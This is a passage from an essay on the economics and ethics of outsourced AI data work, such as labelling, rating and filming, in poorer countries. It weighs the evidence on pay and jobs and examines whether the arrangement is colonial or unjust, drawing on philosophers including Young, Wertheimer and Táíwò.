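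*AI Trainer Salary*, published by Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, reports similar pay for early 2026, with beginners earning $12 to $25 an hour and specialists $75 to $200 or more. All these figures overstate what people earn if they spend much of their time unpaid. A 2018 study cited by Chan and colleagues found that workers on MTurk earned a median of about $2 an hour, largely because they spent time looking for tasks or doing work that clients rejected.

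Most of the better-paid jobs go to people in rich countries. Deel counted more than 70,000 AI trainers at the end of 2025. Of these, 58 per cent were in the United States, 7.2 per cent in India, 4.6 per cent in the Philippines and 1.7 per cent in Kenya. The Kenyan share is about 1,200 people, roughly as many as Sama laid off at once in April 2026. Deel's figures leave out most employees of contractors, so they cover this newer, better-paid market rather than data work as a whole.

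Some employers accept applicants only from certain countries. Of nearly 5,000 openings on 5 December 2026, only 18 per cent were open worldwide, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr*, a job checking the work of AI coding agents, was open in 16 countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Romania and Ukraine, but none in Africa or Asia. Some well-paid jobs are open more widely. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* offered $80 to $90 an hour in most countries.

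Country restrictions make some sense in medicine and law, because a chatbot for American patients or clients has to follow American practice. They are harder to justify for programming, since India has millions of programmers. Country is only one reason pay differs. Even among law, medicine and finance jobs open to Americans, AITraining.jobs found that one platform advertised a median of $300 an hour and another $24.

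### Owners, researchers and computers

GIZ describes two ways in which AI companies profit from data work. They buy labour where wages are low, and they own the resulting data, which they can keep using after paying the workers once. A labeller in a country with no AI companies therefore adds to an asset that someone abroad owns. Most contractors and platforms are also based in rich countries, according to CIPIT, so their profits tend to go there too. India is the main exception among the large suppliers.

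AI research is even more concentrated. Chan and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The United States had 32 per cent of the laboratories but 68 per cent of the staff, so the average laboratory there had about four and a half times as many people as the average one abroad. Only four of the laboratories were in Africa, and the directors of new ones in Ghana and Kenya came from other posts in the same companies or from a competitor.

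Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. China is the only large supplier of data work that also builds many leading models, and its workers do most of this work for Chinese companies.

Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only about 30 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that Africa and South America had very few of these centres. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations used for AI work. A start-up in Nairobi can rent computing power abroad, but it must pay in dollars and depends on a foreign supplier.

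### From labelling to a better job

No study appears to have followed a representative group of data workers into their later jobs. The best evidence is still the Sama trial in Nairobi, which gave some support to the idea that workers move on to better jobs. In Madagascar, promotion was rare.

Chan and colleagues argue that labelling teaches few technical skills, and that anonymous platforms prevent workers from getting to know clients who might train them or pay them more. The first claim is too strong for jobs like labelling canteen trays for Automatik, which required judgement. The second is convincing. Data workers in the United States have similar complaints, and CWA's union report on them, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, has a section on dead-end jobs.

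The new expert jobs are not an obvious next step for a labeller. Sarah Gumpinger, who develops an AI system that gives feedback to trainee professionals, told Cunningham that she needs fairly senior people in each field. Outlining pedestrians for five years does not qualify a labeller as a doctor or an accountant. A Kenyan doctor could in principle go straight into expert work, but only on platforms that accept Kenyans.

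### What models now do themselves

Software can do much of the work that first went to platforms. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT sort tweets and news articles into categories. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than MTurk workers and cost roughly a thirtieth as much. The same year, Meta released 1.1 billion outlines of objects in photographs, more than 99 per cent of them drawn by a model without human help. Models have improved a great deal since then.

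AI models also rate answers. In 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a model compares two answers using a list of written principles and picks the better one. Developers had previously paid people to do this. Google researchers then found that readers liked summaries from a model trained on AI ratings about as much as those from a model trained on human ratings. In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a rater for this step because a computer can check the answer or run the code.

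This has reduced demand for the simplest work without ending demand for people. Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators in September 2025 while planning to hire many more specialists. Cunningham reports that Deel's cross-border hiring of AI trainers grew by 283 per cent that year, and expects automation to put the most pressure on basic labelling. Countries that compete mainly on low wages for simple tasks therefore have the most to lose.

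People still do some work that models handle badly. GIZ notes that people must check synthetic data, which is training data generated by software. Gumpinger found AI-written student answers too predictable to use for training, so her company sometimes pays 25 to 50 people to write answers for a single exercise.

Local languages are another source of demand, because developers need native speakers to check what a model writes. Rojas reports that Outlier has advertised for experts in subjects including Malay at $30 to $50 an hour. This demand could reverse part of the colonial ranking of languages, because a developer in Paris can check French without help but needs someone else to check Malagasy. However, companies have little reason to spend much on a language whose speakers can afford few paid services.

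Filming manual work in India requires no English. 凤凰网 reports that the company Build AI has put head-mounted cameras on 14,000 factory workers and collected more than a million hours of video. Its founder, Eddy Xu, moved the whole team from San Francisco to Bangalore. Colonial schooling has little to do with this choice, since the company needs many kinds of manual work at low wages. Many of the workers filmed do not know what the footage is for, and experts expect demand for it to last only about ten years.

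### Internet cables, jobs and local firms

Supporters of digital outsourcing argue that it brings jobs to places that badly need them. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from Hjort and Poulsen (2019), who used difference-in-differences to study the arrival of undersea internet cables around 2010 in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*. If employment rises by five percentage points near a fibre-optic line and by two farther away, researchers using this method attribute the extra three points to the faster connection.

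In three sets of surveys covering 12 countries, employment rose 2.2 to 7.7 percentage points more in connected places. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, but less educated people gained too. In the countries with firm-level data, firms also exported more. Average incomes rose as well.

In a comment also titled *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Roodman (2024) found that most of these results depend on who counts as connected. Hjort and Poulsen counted only people within about 560 metres of a fibre line as connected, and compared them with people up to 11 kilometres away. But most Africans get broadband through mobile networks, which reach much farther than 560 metres, and many surveys recorded people's locations only by town or district. In one survey, the places counted as connected had less 3G coverage than the others.

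Roodman first corrected some of the data and locations, which lowered the average effect on employment from 3.6 to 2.6 percentage points. When he widened the zones counted as connected to better match mobile coverage, the effect fell to 0.4 or 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.7. These estimates are compatible with a modest gain or with none. Hjort and Poulsen also found brighter lights at night, but this seems to come mainly from a change of satellite between 2009 and 2010. Roodman's definition of a connected place is more plausible, so the cables are now weak evidence that fast internet raises employment.

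Neither analysis separates outsourcing from other uses of the internet. The evidence that data work helps the people who get it is stronger, mainly because of the Sama trial. Filming can also add a lot to a worker's pay. Dilip Kumar Yadav, who works in an Indian shoe factory, earns 19,400 rupees a month and another 300 for each day he wears a camera, according to 凤凰网. Wearing it for 26 days a month would raise his pay by 40 per cent. Workers benefit from these gains even if the buyer gains far more.

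Locally owned firms could keep more of the money in the country where the work is done. In 2021 Chan and colleagues named Fastagger in Kenya, Sebenz.ai in South Africa and Supahands in Malaysia as early examples, but warned that local companies can exploit workers too. allAfrica's *Remote Work 2.0* (2026) describes a more ambitious hope, that Kenyans with AI tools will sell accounting, research and software directly to clients abroad, bypassing contractors such as Sama. But the clients have the same tools and may do the work themselves.

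### Which gaps go back to colonial rule

Colonial rule probably explains part of the general wage gap between countries, because it made many of them poorer, though economists disagree about how much. Immigration rules help keep the gap open. Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared workers of similar age and schooling from 42 countries, some working at home and some in the United States. Those in the United States typically earned several times as much, even after adjusting for prices. If Kenyan labellers could move freely to California, Scale would find it much harder to pay them a Kenyan rate.

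Differences in access to this work among poor countries need an explanation other than colonial rule. Kenya and the Philippines both use English because of colonial rule, but Remotasks shut out Kenyans, while Philippine accounts on Outlier were valuable enough that people in Kenya sold them. The platform's owner chose to exclude Kenyans and could reverse that decision. The contrast between India and the Philippines suggests that state policy also affects ownership.

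Chan and colleagues link the gap in research to colonial exploitation, which they say left many poor countries short of universities. Their explanation is convincing for Congo, which had almost no graduates at independence. India, by contrast, trains many AI researchers but loses most of them to richer countries. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that only about a fifth of leading Indian AI researchers stayed in the country in 2022. The United States has admitted many of these researchers while giving labellers few ways to enter. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas, which may keep more researchers in India.

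A country's access to computing power depends mostly on money, electricity and current policy. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on the number of advanced AI chips that most countries, including India, Kenya and the Philippines, could buy, but it withdrew the rule in May before companies had to comply. India's government has since arranged subsidised access to more than 30,000 of these chips for its researchers and start-ups. Kenya and Madagascar could not easily afford the same, and colonial rule may be one reason.

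## Whether AI labour is colonial, and whether that makes it unjust

People who call AI labour colonial may mean that colonial rule helped to cause it, that it resembles colonial rule, or that it is unjust. Writers often treat these as one claim, but each can be true without the others. Kenyans label English text for American companies partly because British rule brought English to Kenya, but there is nothing unjust about knowing English. Software that logs a data worker's pauses may resemble the kipande, colonial Kenya's pass for African men, without being derived from it. Chinese schools that make students label data before they can graduate may be treating them unjustly, whatever foreign powers once did in China.

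Trade statistics and persistence studies are evidence about causes, but they cannot settle whether today's outsourced AI labour is like colonial rule in the ways that matter, or whether anyone is doing wrong.

### Coloniality and data colonialism

Most academic writing that calls AI colonial draws on Aníbal Quijano's idea of coloniality. He argued that European colonisers in the Americas sorted people into races and gave each race its own kind of work. White people got wages and official posts, while Africans and Indigenous people had to work as slaves or serfs. Slavery and serfdom ended, but Quijano thought the racial ranking survived and still affects who does which jobs in the world economy. Dependency theorists had explained poverty mainly by trade between countries, whereas Quijano gave race and knowledge a central place.

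Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, make the bolder claim that companies now take data from human life much as colonisers once took land, and that this "data colonialism" is a new stage of colonialism and more than a metaphor. It can happen anywhere, because people produce data everywhere. It would apply to both someone in California whose smart glasses record the kitchen and the person in Nairobi who labels the recording.

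That breadth makes the theory less useful for explaining who does data work. It treats both people as sources of data and does not explain why the labeller is in Nairobi. *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech* (Arun, 2025), a review of a later book by Couldry and Mejias, comes closer. Arun argues that the new colonialism builds on the old one, because inherited inequalities determine where people stand in the chain that turns data into profit.

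In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) list online annotation among five "sites of coloniality", along with practices such as testing unfinished software on people in countries with weak legal protection. They acknowledge that annotation can bring economic development and flexible work, but object to the very low pay and the lack of attention to working conditions. Two of them worked at DeepMind, which belongs to Google, a large buyer of data work.

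Mohamed and colleagues offer fairly thin evidence that this labour is colonial in origin. They cite Ronconi on labour law and Bruhn and Gallego on regional incomes in the Americas, none of whom studied data work. They also point out that many annotators live in former colonies, which is only weak evidence of a colonial cause. As remedies, they mainly propose that AI researchers question the assumptions behind their designs and learn from the people their systems affect. This might improve the software without raising anyone's pay.

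James Muldoon, one of the researchers who studied Sama, made a fuller case with Boxi Wu in 2023. They use Quijano's phrase "colonial matrix of power" for combined control over the economy, political authority, gender and knowledge. They argue that AI's supply chain follows colonial patterns, with mines and pollution in poor countries and profits in rich ones. They say its labour does too, because the secure, well-paid jobs are in Western technology centres and the insecure and dangerous ones are mostly elsewhere. Their third argument is that AI spreads Western knowledge and values as though they were universal.

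The description of labour is broadly accurate, although the United States also has many poorly paid data workers. It does not show that colonialism caused this division of labour, since poor countries would probably get the worse jobs whatever had made them poor.

There is good evidence that some AI systems have reflected Western surroundings. Chan and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which image software recognised bridegrooms less accurately in pictures from Ethiopia and Pakistan than in those from the United States. Annotators can seldom correct this, because they normally apply categories the client has chosen. They sometimes have more influence, though. Automatik often changed its labelling guide after questions from Antananarivo.

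### Forced labour and office clerks

An obvious objection to calling AI labour colonial is that companies get images labelled in Kenya and Madagascar without conquering either country. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued in 2019 that data companies' methods are not colonial because they do not involve brutal physical violence. Couldry and Mejias accept that violence plays a smaller part today. But they reply that colonial powers also came to rely on law and supposedly scientific record-keeping, and that the defining feature of colonialism is a few people's claim to the world's resources, by whatever means.

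This definition is possible, but it weakens the moral comparison, because force was a large part of what made colonial labour so bad. A Malagasy man who refused to work on a colonial road could go to prison, whereas an annotator in Antananarivo applied for the job and can resign.

Not all colonial work was forced, however. Colonial offices employed clerks who had been to school, wanted the job and earned more than most of their neighbours, while Europeans kept the senior posts. Madagascar's data workers resemble these clerks much more than forced labourers. Both groups are mostly educated people doing routine work in a foreign language under foreign managers. But the clerks, unlike the data workers, worked for a government that ruled their country without their consent.

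Catriona Gray, who studies the politics of data, argues in *More than Extraction* (2023) that analogies between data and land or oil are "inapt" and hide colonial relations that exist now. Gray's summary of the argument, *Between Knowledge and Value* (E-International Relations), gives dangerous annotation work in former colonies as one example of these relations. Gray also points out that data, unlike oil, does not exist until someone records it.

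Chan and colleagues liken data labelling to colonial resource extraction, but labellers make something new, such as a box drawn around a pedestrian in an image, and do not lose something they already owned. Their complaint is therefore closer to a factory worker's, about pay, safety and who owns the product, than to that of a farmer whose land a settler has taken.

### Local governments and new buyers

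The colonial label can also draw attention away from people in the former colonies who have power. The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022) makes this point, though not about AI, in *What, After All, Is Decolonisation?*, the opening chapter of *Against Decolonisation*. He argues that colonialism ended at independence, when Africans regained the power to make their own history, even if they sometimes made it badly. On this view, blaming colonialism for whatever went wrong afterwards treats Africans as permanent children.

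Táíwò also distinguishes colonialism from what Nkrumah called neo-colonialism. A colonial ruler takes away people's control over their own affairs, while a foreign power after independence can only undermine that control, and its success depends partly on local leaders. The Nigerian politician Obafemi Awolowo went further in 1973, saying the real neo-colonialists were "we Africans ourselves".

Kenya gives this argument some support, because its own politicians proposed the bill that would shield foreign buyers from workers' claims. But a government's freedom to choose matters less when buyers can move the work to Ghana within months. African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?*, a largely sympathetic review, argues that decolonisation can have meanings other than the one Táíwò attacks. One can hold Kenya's government responsible for its labour policy and still think that colonial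 rule left it in a weak bargaining position.

Before taking part in the research on Madagascar and Latin America, the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in *Digital Labor Studies Go Global* (2017) against treating every unequal relationship between countries as neo-colonial. He noted that France and Spain were not among the main buyers of cheap labour on online platforms, while American buyers hired workers in Pakistan and Ukraine, which had never been under American rule. He also objected to treating poor countries as passive, or as suppliers of only minerals and factory goods.

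Casilli's own later research weakened the point about France. French companies were buying a great deal of data work from Madagascar, but through contractors, whose business does not appear in platform statistics. The general warning still holds, because Kenya, India and Venezuela all sell mainly to the United States.

Casilli prefers "coloniality" because it does not depend on which empire ruled which place and can also operate in rich countries. This lets the idea accommodate awkward facts about trade, but it also makes the idea difficult to test. If low-paid work counts as coloniality whether it is done for a former ruler, a new foreign buyer or a domestic company, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the idea.

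China is a problem for the definition of colonialism as Western power. Foreign powers once controlled parts of the country, yet its AI companies now recruit data workers in Kenya. Couldry and Mejias account for this by describing data colonialism as having two centres, China and the West. That fits the facts, but it weakens the link to Europe's old empires, and "colonial" then means little more than "unequal and on a large scale".

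One way to test for coloniality is to ask whether buyers rank people by origin when their work is equally good. Ajay Agrawal, Nicola Lacetera and Elizabeth Lyons studied a similar question on the freelance platform oDesk, now part of Upwork. They reported in 2016 that employers were less likely to hire applicants from poorer countries, but that a verified record of past work on the platform helped those applicants more than it helped others. This suggests that many employers used an applicant's country as a rough guide to quality and relied on it less when they had better information. The study did not separate former colonies from other poor countries, so it cannot show whether the ranking is colonial.

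### "Delve" and African English

One popular claim is that colonial English has directly influenced chatbots. ChatGPT became known for overusing certain words, above all "delve". In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that African workers might be the reason. He wrote that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that AI companies pay people in Africa to rate chatbot answers. If those raters preferred answers that sounded like good English to them, the chatbot would have learned to write that way.

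Chatbots certainly made the word "delves" more common. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined about 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" appeared more than 25 times as often in 2024 as earlier trends predicted. This shows that many scientists were using chatbots, but not why chatbots used the word so often.

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward investigated why chatbots overuse certain words. In one study they identified 21 such words and found no evidence that the training text or the models' design explained the overuse. Comparisons between models were consistent with an influence from human ratings. But when Juzek and Ward asked people to judge texts online, the participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other overused words, possibly because it was already notorious. In a second study, published in 2025, they imitated the rating process and found that participants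 systematically preferred texts containing some of the overused words. Human ratings therefore probably contributed to the overuse.

It is much less certain that the raters' African English was responsible. OpenAI surveyed some of the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. Filipinos and Bangladeshis together made up 44 per cent of respondents and Americans 17 per cent, and Zimbabwe was the only African country represented. The survey covered fewer than 20 people, and OpenAI may have used other raters later. The Kenyans at Sama mainly labelled violent and sexual text so that software could detect it, which would not teach a chatbot to write "delve". Researchers could test the claim by asking Nigerians, Kenyans, Filipinos and Americans to rate the same pairs of answers, but no published study appears to have done so.

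The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' described a different connection in 2025. Kenyan schools teach a formal, elaborate English inherited from British colonial education, so readers now mistake some Kenyans' own writing for a chatbot's. That mistake can harm these writers even if no Kenyan rater influenced a chatbot's vocabulary.

### Jobs that are better than the alternatives

Some economists and philosophers doubt that the arrangement is wrong, whether or not it is colonial. In a 1997 article, *In Praise of Cheap Labor*, the economist Paul Krugman described families who lived on a rubbish dump in Manila and sorted through the waste because this paid better than anything else they could find. He argued that factory jobs making goods for export, however bad, were better than such work, and that the growth of these industries also raised wages elsewhere. He warned that campaigners who insisted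 on much higher pay might drive the jobs away.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski added an argument from choice in 2007. A worker who accepts a bad job shows that she prefers it to her other options, so outsiders who get the job abolished take away the option she thought best. Zwolinski also found it odd that people condemn a company that pays poor workers badly but not one that never hires them, even though the first company helps them a little and the second doesn't help them at all.

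The argument assumes that workers know what they are accepting and that the job is better for them. The first assumption fails in some AI work. The former Sama worker known as MAE says the job description did not mention the sexual content he had to label. The randomised trial in Nairobi found that the second assumption was true of Sama's jobs on average, at least for earnings and employment.

Chris Blattman and Stefan Dercon tested the second assumption in Ethiopia. They worked with five firms, including factories and a commercial farm, that had fewer low-skilled jobs than suitable applicants. They randomly divided nearly 1,000 applicants, most of them young women, into three groups. One group got a job offer, another got $300 and some business training, and a control group got neither.

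A year later, people with job offers earned about the same as the control group. The firms offered more hours but paid less per hour than informal work, such as selling goods in a market. Most people who took the jobs quit within months, often because they found the work unpleasant or dangerous. Each month of it raised the risk of a serious health problem by about one percentage point. The $300 and training raised earnings by 33 per cent. A follow-up after five years found that the groups had become nearly alike again.

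An industrial job is therefore not always an improvement, even for someone who applied for it. But the results do not refute Zwolinski, because the applicants seem to have understood the risks and used the jobs as a stopgap while they looked for something better. Banning the jobs would have taken that stopgap away. The findings are also a poor guide to pay in data work, since Sama's jobs did raise earnings. They are more relevant to content moderation, where the work could also damage workers' health in ways that a year's income would not show.

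### Fair prices and past injustice

A deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer called mutually advantageous exploitation. He discussed an English case from 1903 in which a tug captain told the master of a ship in danger that the price of a tow was "£1,000 or no rope". The master agreed, and the ship's owners were better off paying than losing the ship, but the court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200. The case also answers Zwolinski's puzzle. The captain might have had no duty to sail past that day, but once he was bargaining with a desperate man, he had a duty not to take unfair advantage of him.

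Wertheimer's test for a fair price is roughly what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can exploit the other's lack of options. For one platform, it is possible to estimate how far pay could fall below that. Dube and colleagues' estimate for Amazon's MTurk, that a 10 per cent pay cut loses a client only about 1 per cent of workers, amounts to what economists call an elasticity, e, of 0.1. If v is what an extra hour of work is worth to the client, a client who used all this bargaining power would pay:

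w = v × e / (1 + e) = v × 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.09v

The worker would get about 9 per cent of what the work was worth. Many clients probably do not push pay down this far, but the formula shows how far they could.

The same test could also excuse low pay. So many people in Nairobi want this work that wages there might stay low even if hundreds of buyers competed for workers. Critics who still find that unfair usually point to why so many people need the work. In 1984 the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed that a trade is exploitative if an earlier violation of someone's rights has made the price worse for one side, even if the buyer didn't commit the violation.

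On Steiner's account, colonial history matters to the ethics of a contract signed today. If land seizures and poor schools under British rule lowered what Kenyans can earn now, an American company that pays the going rate in Nairobi gains from those wrongs. Nobody can say how much it gains, because nobody knows what Kenyan wages would otherwise have been. The account also applies where colonial rule explains little. If Venezuela's government violated its citizens' rights and ruined the economy in the process, buyers who paid Venezuelans very little for their work gained from that too.

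Krugman's worry that higher pay would reduce employment remains unanswered. In a 2010 study of campaigns against sweatshops in Indonesia in the 1990s, Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse reported that wages rose substantially in the targeted factories without a significant fall in employment, although profits fell and small plants became more likely to close. Data work may be easier to move than a shoe factory, but labelling was such a small part of the cost of the French AI projects that many buyers could probably pay more without cancelling any.

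### Responsibility for an unjust structure

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for a culprit was often the wrong approach. Her main example was the clothing industry, where shoppers want cheap clothes, brands look for low prices, factory owners compete for orders and governments compete for factories. Most of them act within accepted rules, yet together they leave seamstresses open to abuse. Young called this structural injustice. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions help sustain such a structure shares a responsibility to change it.

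This responsibility is to change the process from now on, and having it does not imply guilt. Courts can still punish a company that has broken the law, as the Kenyan moderators say Meta did. How much each person or company should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they can act with others. Workers share the responsibility because they have the strongest interest in change, though they usually have little power.

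A large buyer of data work has a lot of power and benefits greatly from the work. Such a company would struggle to meet Young's standard while hiding the names of its contractors or ending contracts with little warning. It could pay contractors enough to offer a living wage and year-long contracts, and it could deal with unions of outsourced workers. Since a company that raises its costs alone may lose business, it should also work with competitors and governments on rules that bind every buyer. Lobbying against such rules would be a clear failure to meet the standard. These duties would apply equally to an American buyer in Kenya, a French one in Madagascar and a Chinese one in Guizhou.

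Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's last book, objected that purely forward-looking responsibility lets people off too easily. A company could neglect its duty every year and never be to blame for the years past. Her objection seems right, at least for companies that have long known about the conditions.

### Reparations

Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, gives history a larger role. (He is not the Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò who wrote *Against Decolonisation*.) In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), he argues that slavery and colonialism built a worldwide system that still directs advantages to some people and disadvantages to others. These accumulate across generations, as a family's wealth or debt can. He thinks reparations should aim to build a just world, as well as compensate for past losses or express regret, and that those who inherited the advantages should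 bear more of the cost, even if they did nothing wrong themselves.

His proposals include unconditional cash payments, action against tax havens and a large role for climate policy. They do not deal specifically with data work, but it is fairly clear how they could apply. A company that buys data work would owe something even if it paid its contractors well, because its advantages include capital, universities and computing power that earlier injustice helped to concentrate in rich countries. It could pay more tax in the countries that supply its data, contribute to a fund for cash payments or research there, or give institutions in those countries a share in the models and computers.

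Táíwò would say that Scale AI, founded in 2016, can owe something for colonialism without having colonised anyone, because it inherited a head start, just as an heir can owe money on an estate without having run up the debt. It is harder to say what Chinese companies would owe, because China was partly a victim of the old empires but its companies now have many of the same advantages.

This approach avoids some of the difficulty with Steiner's because nobody has to work out how much colonial rule lowered a particular wage. It does require enough evidence that colonial rule helped produce today's distribution of wealth, which is easier to provide for whole countries than for data work. Most of the money would go to people who have never done data work. That makes sense if the injustice is much larger than one industry, but data workers would still need better contracts from the companies that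 buy their work.
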